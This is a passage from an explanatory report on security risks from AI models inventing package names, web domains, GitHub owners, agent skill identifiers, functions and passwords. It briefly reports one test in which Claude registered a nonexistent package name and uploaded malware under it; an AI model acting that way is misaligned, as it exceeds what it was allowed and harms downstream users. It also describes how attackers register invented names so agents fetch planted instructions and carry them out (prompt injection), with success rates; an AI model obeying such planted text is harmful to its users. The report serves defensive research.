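Code on the public web is full of such names, and most of them are correct in their original context. A model that learns a name without that context can suggest it as a package to install. This would also explain why invented package names repeat while the invented birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' example did not, since the package names were in the training data and the wrong birthdays probably weren't.

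Finding a name in training data does not prove that the model learned it there, since a plausible name could appear in a huge collection of text and a model could also generate it independently. Of the eight models, only OLMo has disclosed training data, so for the other seven the search could only cover text that they may have been trained on. None of these studies ran the more direct test of removing a name from the training data, retraining the model and checking whether it still invented the name.

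#### Module names

If module names are a major cause, different models should make the same mistakes, because they are all trained on public code that contains the same module names. Zheng and colleagues found this pattern in Rust. For module names mistaken for packages, the average Jaccard similarity between models was about 0.44, compared with about 0.16 for other invented names. About 55% of the module names came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other names.

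This comparison probably overstates the effect. Models produce the same name more often when it is correct than when it is invented, and some of the supposed module errors may have been correct code. Churilov removed 26 names for this reason, more than a fifth of the 121 PyPI names on the earlier universal list.

After the corrections, 88 universal PyPI names still remained. A few could be module names of rare packages, but Churilov notes that few models produce most names of that kind. Confusion about module names therefore seems to explain some of the agreement between models, but probably not all of it.

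#### Naming conventions

A model can also produce a wrong name by applying a naming convention too broadly, as in the OpenTelemetry example. Four of the 16 universal npm names are Ember module names, and they account for 148 of the 209 mentions. Krishna and colleagues list naming conventions among the possible reasons error rates differ between languages. These examples fit the explanation, but neither study tested it. One test would be to check whether models make fewer mistakes in registries with simpler conventions.

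Churilov argues that shared training text and naming conventions both lead models from different companies to invent the same wrong names. These two causes are hard to separate, because models learn the conventions from the same text. If Churilov is right, a company that trains its model to stop inventing a particular name would protect its own users, but other companies' models could still recommend that name.

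## Do models also invent web addresses that attackers can register?

Language models invent web addresses as well as package names, and attackers can register some of these addresses. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the largest study, *Phantom Squatting*, in June 2026. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports a smaller test from 2025. (Phishing means tricking people into giving away passwords or other private information, often with a fake website.) Both companies sell protection against such attacks and advertise it alongside their findings, so their conclusions need checking against their data.

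### Which parts of an address an outsider can claim

The address `help.brand.test/login` has three parts, and different people control them. (Nobody can register a name ending in `.test`, which exists for examples like this one.)

| Part | In the example | Who can create it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | `brand.test` | Anyone, if nobody owns it yet |
| Subdomain | `help` | The owner of the domain |
| Path | `/login` | Whoever runs the website |

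If a model invents the path, the request still reaches the real company's server, which normally returns an error page. If it invents the subdomain, the browser finds no server because the name has no entry in the domain name system (DNS), and only the domain's owner can add one. An invented domain also has no server at first, but anyone can register it, usually within minutes and for a few dollars. The new owner then controls every subdomain and path under it, so one registration can bring the owner visitors from many invented addresses.

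*ClaimMirage* (2026) explains that adding a label to the left of a domain creates a subdomain, while editing the name itself produces a different domain. So `help.brand.test` belongs to the owner of `brand.test`, but anybody could own `brand-help.test`. This difference is easy to miss when reading an address. Attackers have long registered domains that combine a brand with another word, a practice called combosquatting.

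These rules have exceptions on shared platforms. In a GitHub address, the first part of the path is a username, and anyone can register one that isn't taken. Li and Gao found that between 5.8% and 18.0% of the GitHub accounts in generated code did not exist, depending on the model. Some services that deliver files to websites build their addresses from npm package names, so an attacker could make an invented address work by publishing the missing package on npm.

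Outsiders can sometimes take over subdomains too, if a company stops using an outside service but leaves the DNS record that points to it in place. Unit 42 found 317,000 domains with unsafe leftover records in its DNS data, but an invented subdomain would have to match one of them by chance.

### Invented API endpoints

Programs also use web addresses. An API, or application programming interface, lets a program use an online service, such as one that processes payments. The program sends requests to an address called an endpoint. If a developer copies code with an endpoint on an unregistered domain, the requests fail. Once an attacker registers the domain, the requests reach the attacker's server, along with any passwords, access keys or customer data they contain.

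In a hypothetical example from Unit 42, a developer asks an assistant how to set up notifications from a cloud system. The assistant supplies a made-up address, and an attacker who owns the domain collects the data the system sends. The victim's own program sends the data, so a false endpoint, unlike a malicious package, doesn't have to run any code on the victim's computer. Encryption would not protect the data, since an attacker who controls the domain can obtain a valid certificate for it.

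Li and Gao looked for web addresses that attackers could register in code from the four GPT and Llama models they tested. They tried to reach each address, then checked with a domain seller whether the domains that failed were available. On average, 1.67% to 3.35% of the domains were available to register or buy, depending on the model. Between 13% and 23% of the links led to missing files on real websites, which an outsider normally can't exploit.

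Some of the available domains had once been real websites. GPT-4o-mini gave the former website of an npm package that people still download several hundred times a week, but the owner had let the domain expire. A model can therefore reproduce a real address correctly and still send users to a domain that an attacker could buy.

The four models seldom gave the same available domain, with an average overlap of 0.70%. They were small or old even when Li and Gao published their results in 2025, so the rates may not apply to current models.

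### Asking a model where to log in

Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands in areas such as finance, retail and technology. The researchers used ordinary questions, for example posing as a customer who had lost a bookmark. Over several rounds, the models gave 131 different hostnames (a hostname is a domain with any subdomain in front of it), which belonged to 97 domains:

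- 64 domains (66%) belonged to the right brand.
- 28 domains (29%) were unregistered, parked or inactive.
- 5 domains (5%) belonged to unrelated businesses.

An attacker could not register all 28 domains in the second group. Parked domains already have owners, who may be willing to sell, and inactive domains may have owners too. Netcraft did not publish separate figures for the unregistered domains.

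Netcraft asked chatbots where to log in, and over a third of the different domains they gave were outside the brand's control. It concluded that over a third of users could be sent to such a site, but the data do not support this because Netcraft counted each domain once, however many answers it appeared in. Suppose a model answers the same question 100 times, giving the right domain 98 times and two different wrong domains once each. Two of the three domains are wrong (67%), but only 2% of the answers are. Netcraft's figure could also be too low, if a model gave the same wrong domain repeatedly.

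The 34% is a share of the 97 domains, but news reports repeated the mistake. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *AI Models Mislead Users on Login URLs* that the models gave wrong answers more than one-third of the time. Doyle (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Pointing Users to Phishing Sites*, described the 34% as a share of the 131 login addresses, as Netcraft itself had done in one place.

Netcraft also reported that the models did worse with credit unions and regional banks than with global companies, and suggested that this was because smaller brands appear less often in training data. This is plausible, but Netcraft published no figures for it.

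#### An existing phishing page

In Netcraft's best-known example, the AI search engine Perplexity recommended a real phishing page rather than an invented address. A user had asked for the login page of the bank Wells Fargo, and the top link led to a page that imitated the bank. That page already existed on Google Sites, a free service where anyone can publish under Google's own domain, so nobody had to predict and register an invented domain.

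TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) describes a similar problem with fake shopping sites in ChatGPT's results. Attackers can also build a fake service and advertise it where AI coding assistants will find it, as Netcraft found with an API for the Solana blockchain.

#### Models with web search

Even with a search tool, models sometimes invent web addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked 53,090 addresses that ten systems had cited as sources. They counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, had no copy of it. By this measure, each system invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of the addresses it cited.

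The two systems that write long research reports had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight that ran a simpler search. Rao and colleagues suspect that models sometimes blend the addresses of pages they have retrieved. Their measure is inexact because the archive misses some real pages.

These figures don't show how many addresses an attacker could register, because the researchers did not separate invented domains from wrong paths on real websites. Unit 42 tried to separate them.

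### Unit 42's count of invented addresses

Unit 42 used an automated system to research 913 brands and write 685,339 prompts about them. It designed the prompts to exploit known weaknesses of language models, such as their tendency to accept a false premise. It ran the prompts on two models at three temperature settings. Unit 42 doesn't name the models but describes both as small, low-cost versions released in April and June 2025.

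The models produced about 2.1 million different addresses, and 809,455 of them (37.28%) did not resolve, meaning Unit 42 could not reach anything there. Unit 42 sorted these failures by which part of the address was wrong. The numbers in the table are approximate, and the first two are calculated from Unit 42's percentages.

| Part that was wrong | Share of failed addresses | Number |
|---|---|---|
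| Path | 49.7% | 402,000 |
| Subdomain | 39.5% | 320,000 |
| Domain | 10.8% | 87,630 |

On these figures, about 4% of all the addresses had an invented domain. The model with the lower failure rate (27.5% of its addresses, compared with 44.6% for the other model) invented domains more often. A fifth of its failures were domain errors, which amounts to 5.5% of all its addresses, compared with roughly 3% for the other model. The number of broken links is therefore a poor guide to how many domains an attacker could register.

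None of these percentages measures how often ordinary users receive an invented address. Unit 42 used prompts designed to cause errors and ignored answers without an address, including "I don't know" answers. It also counted each different address once, as Netcraft had done with domains, so a correct address that appeared thousands of times counted no more than a wrong one that appeared once. Larger models might also do better.

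Another 13,229 addresses (0.61%) led to sites that security systems had marked as malicious, mostly for spreading malware. As in the Perplexity case, these sites already existed when Unit 42 checked them.

#### Where the 250,000 domains come from

Unit 42 also reports about 250,000 unregistered domains, which doesn't fit its own breakdown. An address contains only one domain, so the 87,630 addresses with invented domains can account for at most 87,630 of them. The other 162,000 or more would have to come from addresses that Unit 42 classed as path or subdomain errors, which it describes as errors on domains that somebody already owns.

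One of its cases suggests an explanation. A model gave an address with the subdomain `admin` on a domain that nobody had registered. If Unit 42 sorted addresses by their form, it would have counted this one as a subdomain error, even though the whole domain was invented. Unit 42 later reduced each failed address to its domain and checked whether anyone owned that domain, which would have found the additional domains.

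If this explanation is right, the 10.8% figure is much too low. Each of the 250,000 domains must appear in at least one address, so at least 31% of the failed addresses, and about 11.5% of all the addresses, had a domain that an outsider could register. Unit 42 does not explain the discrepancy, so the share of registrable domains in its data is uncertain.

### The two postal-service cases

Unit 42 put the unregistered domains on a watch list to see whether anyone would register them. In two cases, attackers used a listed domain to imitate a national postal service.

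On 8 March 2026, the system produced 13 addresses under a domain that resembled the name of a postal service's online marketplace. Both models gave this domain, and it came up at every temperature setting. An attacker registered it 23 days later and put up a copy of the marketplace that stole payment details and identity documents. Unit 42 noticed the registration on the day it happened.

The attacker had built the fake shop with an AI coding assistant and left the assistant's project folder on the server. According to session logs, the attacker had used the assistant to copy real shop pages and write the software that collected the stolen data. The attacker called the control panel "Montana".

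The other case began on 18 February 2026, when both models invented a domain that combined a postal service's name with an ordinary word. An attacker registered it 51 days later, on 10 April, and used it to offer a malicious Android app. The page copied the postal service's design and claimed a rating of 4.8 stars and more than two million users. Unit 42 detected the site within hours.

Unit 42 describes four more matches:

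| Imitated company | When the domain was registered |
|---|---|
| Sports-betting company | 45 days after a model gave it |
| Another sports-betting company | 40 days after |
| Regional European bank | 35 days after, not for the first time |
| Bank in the United Arab Emirates | 11 months before |

The same attacker registered both betting domains within 18 minutes and aimed them at users in Bangladesh.

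### Did the attackers get the names from a model?

The matches show only that models and attackers came up with the same names. They don't establish Unit 42's conclusion that attackers are registering invented domains to catch traffic from AI systems. The OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, repeats that conclusion as an established fact.

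People who want to imitate a brand have always chosen plausible domains, and language models also produce them, so both can arrive at the same name. In the case of the bank in the United Arab Emirates, an attacker registered the false domain on 1 April 2025, before the second of Unit 42's models came out. Unit 42 itself treats this as a case where a person and the models chose the name independently. The later matches could have happened the same way.

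Unit 42 had no comparison group to show how often attackers register similar domains anyway. Mashood and Nabeel (2026) give some idea in *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, which covers domains that first appeared on VirusTotal, a service that checks files and websites for threats, between January and May 2026. Of the domains that attackers had apparently created themselves, 114,034 contained a brand name, or about 750 a day. The real number is somewhat lower because the search also counted accidental matches, such as domains containing "login", which matched "logi", the search term for Logitech.

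Attackers register so many false brand domains that a list of 250,000 plausible names will probably include a few they chose independently. If each name had only a 1 in 50,000 chance of being registered by an attacker during the study, the expected number of matches would be 250,000 / 50,000 = 5, the same as the number of later registrations Unit 42 describes.

Criminals impersonate postal services especially often. Unit 42's *The Smishing Deluge* links 136,933 domains registered since January 2024 to a single campaign of fraudulent text messages. The attackers imitated the US Postal Service more than any other organisation, and also postal or delivery services in countries such as Canada, France and Germany. They sent people to the fake sites through the text messages, so they didn't need a chatbot to recommend them. Most of the domains had a peculiar form that a model would be unlikely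 to invent, so the total is a poor guide to how often an invented address would match one.

The attacker's use of an AI coding assistant in the Montana case is limited evidence that a model suggested the domain. Unit 42 argues that the attacker and Unit 42's own system both found the domain through a model's predictions, but the logs it describes are about building the fake shop, and it reports no exchange in which the assistant suggested the domain.

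A better test would compare the invented domains with a control group. Researchers could combine the same brands with common words, keep only the combinations that nobody had registered, and watch both lists for several months. If attackers registered the invented domains more often, the models' output would be a better predictor of registrations than ordinary guesswork. Researchers would still need direct evidence, such as chat logs, to prove that the attackers had consulted a model.

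Unit 42 also argues that the models can't have learned the malicious domains from their training data, because both models came out before attackers registered the domains. That timing is right for the postal domains, but not for the domain of the bank in the United Arab Emirates. The European bank's domain had been registered before, so the models may have learned it from an earlier use.

If a model keeps recommending a domain after an attacker has registered it, users may end up on the attacker's site, regardless of how the attacker got the idea. Unit 42 showed that the models it used could produce these domains, but it didn't show that ordinary questions would lead to them. Two of the three sample questions it published for the Montana case are about a payment test system and an administrators' dashboard, which shoppers would have little reason to ask about. The third, about a billing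 page, is closer to what a customer might ask.

### Why filters have trouble with new domains

Many web filters block domains that appear on a list of known threats or have a poor reputation score. A newly registered domain has no history, so these filters may let people visit it until somebody reports the site or a scanner detects a problem. Attackers can delay detection by showing harmless pages to automated scanners and the malicious page to human visitors.

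Mashood and Nabeel found that half of the attackers' domains first appeared on VirusTotal more than 60 days after registration, and only 7.4% appeared within one day. Some attackers register domains long before they use them, so much of that delay may have passed before any attack began. But in the text-message campaign, 71.3% of the domains were active for less than a week, so many had probably served their purpose before filters could block them.

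Any newly registered phishing domain lacks a history, although Unit 42 presents this as an advantage that invented domains have over ordinary phishing. The more important difference is that ordinary phishing usually reaches victims through an email or text message, which a filter can inspect, whereas a chatbot's answer doesn't pass through an email filter.

Attackers who rely on chatbots also face a disadvantage, because they have to register an invented domain and keep it running until a model sends visitors there, which gives filters more time to identify it. An attacker who sends out text messages can abandon a domain after two days.

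Brands could register the invented domains themselves, but just two models produced 250,000 domains for 913 brands, or about 270 per brand. Netcraft considers this impractical because models will keep inventing new variations. Watching for registrations, as Unit 42 did, is cheaper. A watch list can be useful even if no attacker consults a model, as long as it predicts attackers' choices better than a list of brand names combined with common words, but Unit 42 did not make that comparison.

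## What happens when an AI agent acts on an invented name?

When a chatbot invents a name, a person still has to copy it into a command and may notice it looks odd. An agent can run commands, download files and install software itself, so it can use an invented name before anyone sees it.

Suppose a user wants an agent to download a project from GitHub, the code-sharing site. A repository's address there has two main parts, the account that owns it and the name of the repository. People remember the names of projects better than the names of their owners, which are often obscure, so the user gives only the project's name. The agent then does the rest:

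1. The model works out the full address by recalling the owner, looking it up or guessing.
2. The agent downloads the repository at that address, which programmers call cloning it.
3. The agent may read the project's files, such as the introduction known as the README, and follow instructions it finds there.

If the model guesses the wrong owner and an attacker has registered that account, the attacker decides what the agent reads. Ordinary text can be enough for an attack, without the code that a malicious package needs, because the agent can run commands on its own. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text and a model that reads them follows them as if they came from its user.

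Attackers usually have to send such text to a particular victim, for instance in an email or a calendar invitation. An agent that acts on an invented name fetches the text itself, so one repository could reach anyone whose agent makes the same mistake. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) call this "adversarial hallusquatting" in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* and warn that an attacker could use it to assemble a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

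### Projects newer than the model

Spira and colleagues first tested six models without any tools. They gave each model the name of a repository and asked for the command to download it, 100 times for each of 15 repositories. Ten dated from 2025 and were on GitHub's list of trending projects. The other five dated from 2013 to 2018. The table shows how often each model named the wrong owner, in percent.

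| Model | Ten recent repositories | Five old repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.3 | 0 |
| Average | 92.4 | 0.9 |

There were 60 pairings of a model with a recent repository, and in 53 of them the model never named the right owner.

The researchers attribute the gap to training cutoffs, the dates at which models' training text ends. That text can't include the owner of a project that started later. Claude Opus 4.5's results fit this explanation fairly well. It always named the right owner for the two repositories from January and February 2025 and, with one exception, never did for the later ones.

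The exception was a repository from the second half of 2025, for which Claude Opus 4.5 was right 77% of the time. Its owner has published other projects with similar names, so the model may have inferred the owner from the repository's name.

A model can also name the wrong owner for a project that is older than its cutoff if the project is obscure. Spira and colleagues tested one more repository, from September 2024. Google gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that model and four others named the same wrong owner in 76% to 87% of their answers.

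The five old repositories each have more than 180,000 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks), while most of the recent ones have fewer than 30,000, so fame may explain part of the gap between the two groups' averages. These averages cover only ten new projects and five of the best-known projects on GitHub, so they are weak evidence about the millions in between.

Newer models will probably name the owners of these ten repositories correctly, but they will make the same errors on projects that started after their training cutoffs. The trending list will always include some of those projects.

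### Which wrong owners an attacker can register

Most of the wrong addresses would be no use to an outsider. It depends on what the model gives as the owner:

| Owner in the model's answer | Result | Who could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| An account that does not exist | The download fails | Anyone who registers the account |
| A real account with no repository of that name | The download fails | Only the holder of that account |
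| A real account with another repository of that name | The user gets the wrong code | Only the holder of that account |
| A placeholder, such as "username" | The command doesn't work as written | Normally nobody |

In the tests of recent repositories, 27% of the answers (1,602 of 6,000) named an account that anyone could have registered. That is about three in ten of the wrong answers. The share ranged from 2.8% to 58% across repositories. Between 34% and 64% of the addresses, depending on the model, named a real account unrelated to the project.

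Li and Gao found a smaller share of nonexistent GitHub accounts in generated code. The rate is higher here probably because the chosen projects were very new.

Some of the unregistered accounts follow a pattern so simple that an attacker could predict them without querying a model. In 26 of the 60 pairings, a single address made up more than half of the answers.

### Searching before downloading

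An agent with a search tool doesn't have to rely on the model's memory. Spira and colleagues tested this with Cursor CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal window. They used three models, five repositories and up to nine ways of wording the request. Of 1,500 runs, 1,381 produced an address:

| | Right address | Wrong address |
|---|---|---|
| The agent searched the web first | 877 (93.4%) | 62 (6.6%) |
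| The agent did not search | 4 (0.9%) | 438 (99.1%) |

The agent skipped the search in 32% of these runs.

The agents, not the researchers, chose when to search, so the runs with a search could differ from the others in other ways. But another test makes it hard to explain the gap by anything except the search. On the ten recent repositories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 31% of its runs, and it was right in all of those runs and none of the others.

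Whether an agent searched depended on the model and the wording of the request. When the user told the agent to download a repository, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs and gave a wrong address in 12%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 21% and was wrong in 79%. When the user asked only to see the command, Gemini almost never searched and was wrong in 98% of runs, while Claude searched about half the time and was wrong in 50%. A user has no obvious way to know which wording will make an agent search.

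Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, searched in only about 15% of 500 runs, and all its correct answers came from those runs. In 26% of all runs, it produced an address that an attacker could have registered. Four of the six models tested in Cursor CLI gave wrong addresses 1.5% to 8% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave none in 155 usable answers.

Spira and colleagues conclude that the choice of application is critical. They may be right, but they ran Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Flash and did not test that model in Cursor CLI, so any difference between the two applications' results could be due to the model.

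Searching does not always help. One of the repositories shares its name with another project, and Gemini 3 Flash gave a wrong address for that repository in 55% of runs, even though it searched every time.

The 93.4% figure may also be too high for a real attack. Nobody had registered the false addresses during these tests, so a search could not have returned them. If an attacker had put a convincing copy of the project at one of them, the agent might have had to choose between two similar results.

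An agent that only checks whether a name exists has less protection than one that searches for the real project. The security company TrendAI, for example, connected Cursor to tools that look up each proposed package in live registries. The lookup catches a name that nobody has registered, but it would miss one that an attacker has.

### Agent skills

Spira and colleagues found similar mistakes with skills, the written instructions that users install for an agent. Yuan and colleagues had earlier studied skill names that models invent when they recommend something. In Spira's tests, the user instead asked for a real skill by name, and the agent only had to find that skill's identifier in the catalogue.

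The tests used OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run themselves and contact through messaging apps. Its official catalogue, ClawHub, lists more than 56,000 skills.

For one of the most downloaded skills, four models failed in all 40 attempts. In 38 of them, they chose an identifier that nobody had registered, and in the other two they chose a different existing skill. The researchers then tried 14 skills with Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten times each. The agent chose an unregistered identifier in 127 of the 140 attempts. Two other assistants that use ClawHub made the same kinds of mistake.

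These samples are too small to give a rate for the whole catalogue. The researchers also picked the 14 skills because their names seemed likely to cause trouble, and repeating a request ten times gives no information about other skills.

In some cases the agent dropped a word from the name the user had typed. Spira and colleagues think this happens because the word appears throughout ClawHub's installation instructions, so the model treats it as filler. In other cases the skill's catalogue title differed from its identifier, and the agent built an identifier from the title, so even a user who copied the title from ClawHub's page could end up with the wrong skill. Training cutoffs don't explain either kind of error.

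Searching the catalogue did not reliably fix this. English searches for three skills with Chinese documentation did not return the right skill in the first ten results.

A wrong name harms the user only if the agent then does what the attacker wants. In Spira and colleagues' end-to-end tests, six coding assistants carried out the planted instructions in 20% to 65% of attempts, and three personal assistants did so in 40% to 100%.

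### Whose problem is it?

Spira and colleagues reported their findings to the companies and projects involved between February and May 2026. Most of them replied that the problem lay outside their responsibility:

| Organisation | Reply |
|---|---|
| GitHub | This is not a security risk in GitHub, where creating a repository under a free name is "expected behavior". |
| Cursor | The report earns no reward, because the programme excludes prompt injections, including requests to clone an untrusted repository. |
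| Google | The company filed a bug with the product team, which would decide whether a fix was necessary. |
| OpenAI | The content of a model's answers is out of scope unless it has a further security impact that can be verified directly. |
| Anthropic | The report concerns a model's errors in other companies' products, and the programme excludes both such errors and the hijacking of dependencies. |
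| ClawHub | Invented identifiers are a supply-chain risk, but resolving names correctly is a matter for the agent, and ClawHub's scans block malicious skills. |

Several of these replies came from bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. A report can fall outside a programme's rules and still describe a real problem. Anthropic, for instance, referred the researchers to a separate address for reports about model behaviour, but the researchers had received no answer from that address when they published.

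In its reply, Cursor treated the download as the user's decision. OpenClaw made a similar argument and closed the report because its security policy excludes harm from skills that a trusted operator has chosen to install. But in these tests the user asked for a real project or skill and the agent substituted another, so the user never decided to trust the attacker's account.

GitHub has a better case because its servers receive a valid request for a repository that exists, and they can't detect that the user wanted a different one. Spira and colleagues suggest that GitHub could make repository names unique across the site. This would be a drastic change, because unrelated projects often share a name and developers' working copies of a project normally keep its name.

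Companies that train models can't include projects that don't exist yet in the training data, but they can train a model to search when it isn't sure. The agent's developer seems best placed to prevent the error, since the agent has both the user's request and the address the model chose. Spira and colleagues recommend that agents always search before fetching anything. Of the coding-assistant makers that replied, Cline came closest to accepting this, saying it would consider warnings or guardrails.

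ClawHub can do more than GitHub because it writes the installation instructions that agents read and runs the search. It told the researchers that it was considering reserving risky names, checking new skills for near-matches and making agents confirm a skill's details before installing it.

Its point about malware scans is partly fair. Spira and colleagues published only harmless copies of real skills, so their results don't show how often a malicious one would get past the scans. But they cite other research that found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub, so the scans clearly miss some.

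### When the documentation is wrong

An agent can also try to install a nonexistent package because it is following a company's own instructions. In August 2026 the security researcher Alon Hertz reported finding such instructions in llms.txt files. A website publishes an llms.txt file to give AI systems a short guide to its contents, and a software company's file may include installation commands. Jeremy Howard proposed the format in September 2024, according to Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026), which examined 584,107 of these files.

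Hertz looked at about 15,000 companies and collected 8,565 files from 6,214 domains, according to 三村 (2026), *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク*. The installation and setup instructions in these files contained more than 237 package names, domains and subdomains that an outsider could have claimed. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that these names came from about 120 sites, or roughly 2% of the domains.

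Some of the packages had moved or no longer existed, and others had never existed under the name given. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* lists typing errors and outdated instructions as sources of these names, and TechRadar adds that AI-written documentation may be another. An invented name can spread this way once people copy it. This happened with react-codeshift, which Eriksen found in more than 230 GitHub repositories (*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*).

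Hertz's team, Pandex, registered some of the unclaimed names and published harmless packages that did nothing but report each installation. The first report arrived within four minutes. Hertz says it came from inside a Fortune 500 company and that another followed within an hour. TechRadar reports a few dozen more.

These reports show that a computer ran the code, but not that an agent had read an llms.txt file. Security companies automatically install new packages to inspect them. In one of Anthropic's tests, a document named a package that didn't exist, and Claude registered the name and uploaded malware under it. One of the 15 outside systems that downloaded the package was such a scanner, according to Sophos. Hertz has not named the companies, so outsiders can't check which installations came from agents.

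A separate test by Hertz gives more direct evidence. It covered five combinations of models and settings in two agent programs. In some runs, the task mentioned only a vendor's name. The agent found the vendor's documentation by itself and installed the unclaimed package listed there. TechRadar names Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes among the agents that installed such packages.

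Most llms.txt files probably pose little danger, because hardly anything reads them. The marketing-software company Ahrefs found that 97% of the files on sites using its analytics service received no visits in May 2026. But among the AI tools that did fetch them, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code ranked second. This is worrying because a coding agent may be able to run the commands it finds, unless its owner restricts what it can install.

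Searching the web prevented most of the errors with GitHub repositories, but it would not help here. A search leads the agent to the vendor's official documentation, which contains the wrong name. The agent would also have to check who published the package.

In one case, Clerk, a company that provides login systems, told readers of its documentation to run a tool by its command name. npx, the program that runs such commands, looks for the tool on the user's computer and can fetch a package of the same name from npm if the tool isn't there. An attacker had already registered that name and published a package that sent information about the user's computer to an outside server. After Hertz reported it, Clerk changed its instructions to specify the official package.

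## Which repeated mistakes can be exploited without registering an invented name?

If a model gives many users the same password, an attacker who knows it doesn't have to register anything. Models also reuse secret keys, choose old package versions with known flaws and write the same insecure code in different programs. The functions they invent are more like invented package names, but are usually of little use to an attacker.

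### Invented functions and parameters

A package contains functions that a program can call, and many functions accept parameters, which are named settings. A model can choose a real package but call a function that the package doesn't contain, or call a real function with a parameter it doesn't accept. Such a call normally just crashes the program, and an outsider can't add the missing function to the package.

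The error can still cause a security problem if the program handles it badly. Suppose a website calls an invented function to check whether a visitor may open a file. If the surrounding code catches the error and opens the file anyway, every visitor has access to it. Programmers call this failing open. A quick test by somebody with permission wouldn't reveal the problem, because the file would open as expected.

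*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 13 models invent functions in three popular Python packages. In one test, each model received a description of a function, the package's version number and real code with the call to that function missing. The table shows results in percent for functions that had changed between versions of PyTorch, a machine-learning package.

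| Model | Invented function | Real but wrong function |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.7 | 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.8 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.3 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 18.3 | 17.4 |

GPT-5.5 did even better with the other two packages, inventing 1.2% of functions for NumPy and 0.5% for SciPy. Rates in everyday code are probably lower, because the test used functions chosen for being hard to keep track of and gave the models no tools or extra time to reason. Newer models don't always do better, as the two Claude models show, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did invent fewer functions than its predecessor in another test, which asked for a function's name without showing any code.

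Models invent parameters too, but less often when they write code than when they list a function's parameters from memory. For PyTorch functions whose parameters had changed, 3.5% of the parameters in GPT-5.1's code were missing from the functions' official definitions, compared with 26.3% in its lists. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 2.5% and 6.5%. Some of these parameters may still be valid, because certain functions accept parameters that their official definitions don't list.

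A call to the wrong real function can be harder to notice than a call to an invented one, because the program may run. Cipollone and colleagues found that models often fall back on a familiar function that exists in most versions. Dasu and colleagues saw a similar problem when they tested impossible requests. Of the made-up answers, 43% were programs that could run and were wrong only in what their comments or explanations claimed. A user who trusts such a claim may rely on a protection that the program doesn't provide.

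Some published rates for invented functions are too high. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) reports that models used non-existent library features in 8.1% to 40% of responses. The lower figure seems to be GPT-4's result on one benchmark, where it is a share of failed answers. Only about 23% of GPT-4's answers on that benchmark failed, so the share of all answers would be roughly 2%. The researchers also checked 200 apparent inventions from each of three benchmarks by hand. In two of them, about a third came from unclear questions rather than from the model.

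### Passwords

Language models are badly suited to generating passwords because they produce likely text, and a strong password is random. In *Vibe Password Generation*, published in February 2026, the AI security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password 50 times, each time in a new conversation. The model gave only 30 different passwords, and one of them came up 18 times.

Irregular measured the passwords' strength in bits of entropy. If each possible character *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy of one character is

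*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

A character chosen at random from 70 equally likely ones has 6.13 bits of entropy, so a random 16-character password has about 98 bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities. The first character of Claude's passwords had only 2.08 bits, because more than half of the passwords began with the same letter. The whole password had about 27 bits, equivalent to about 134 million equally likely passwords. For a 20-character password from GPT-5.2, Irregular used the model's output probabilities to estimate about 20 bits, compared with more than 120 for a random password of that length.

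Even the 27-bit estimate is too high, because the calculation treats the characters as independent when they are not. A single password made up 36% of the sample. Limits on login attempts normally protect against guessing, but they help much less when one guess is so likely to be right.

Raising the temperature reduced password repetition but didn't eliminate it. In ten attempts with Claude, the most common password appeared all ten times at the lowest setting and twice at the highest.

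A user may not know that a model has chosen a password. Coding agents often need one for tasks such as setting up a database, and they don't always run a program to generate it randomly. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually ran such a program when Irregular asked it to "generate" a password, but not when asked to "suggest" one. With some agents, asking for a "secure" database server often led to a properly random password, while leaving out that word could lead to one the model had made up.

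GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked passwords and keys, repeated the experiment with 40 models and collected 200 passwords from each. Only 35% of Claude Opus 4.6's passwords were unique. The GPT-5 models never repeated a whole password, but their passwords shared patterns and fragments, which can still make them predictable.

GitGuardian then searched 34 million passwords that people had exposed on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. It classified 28,000 of them, about 0.08%, as made by a model, and concluded that the problem was not widespread. The count is uncertain because GitGuardian classified the passwords by statistical resemblance. Its strict threshold may have missed some that models made, and people may have made some of those it counted. The sample also contains only passwords that were already public, so it can't show how many private systems use a model's passwords.

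### Secret keys in web applications

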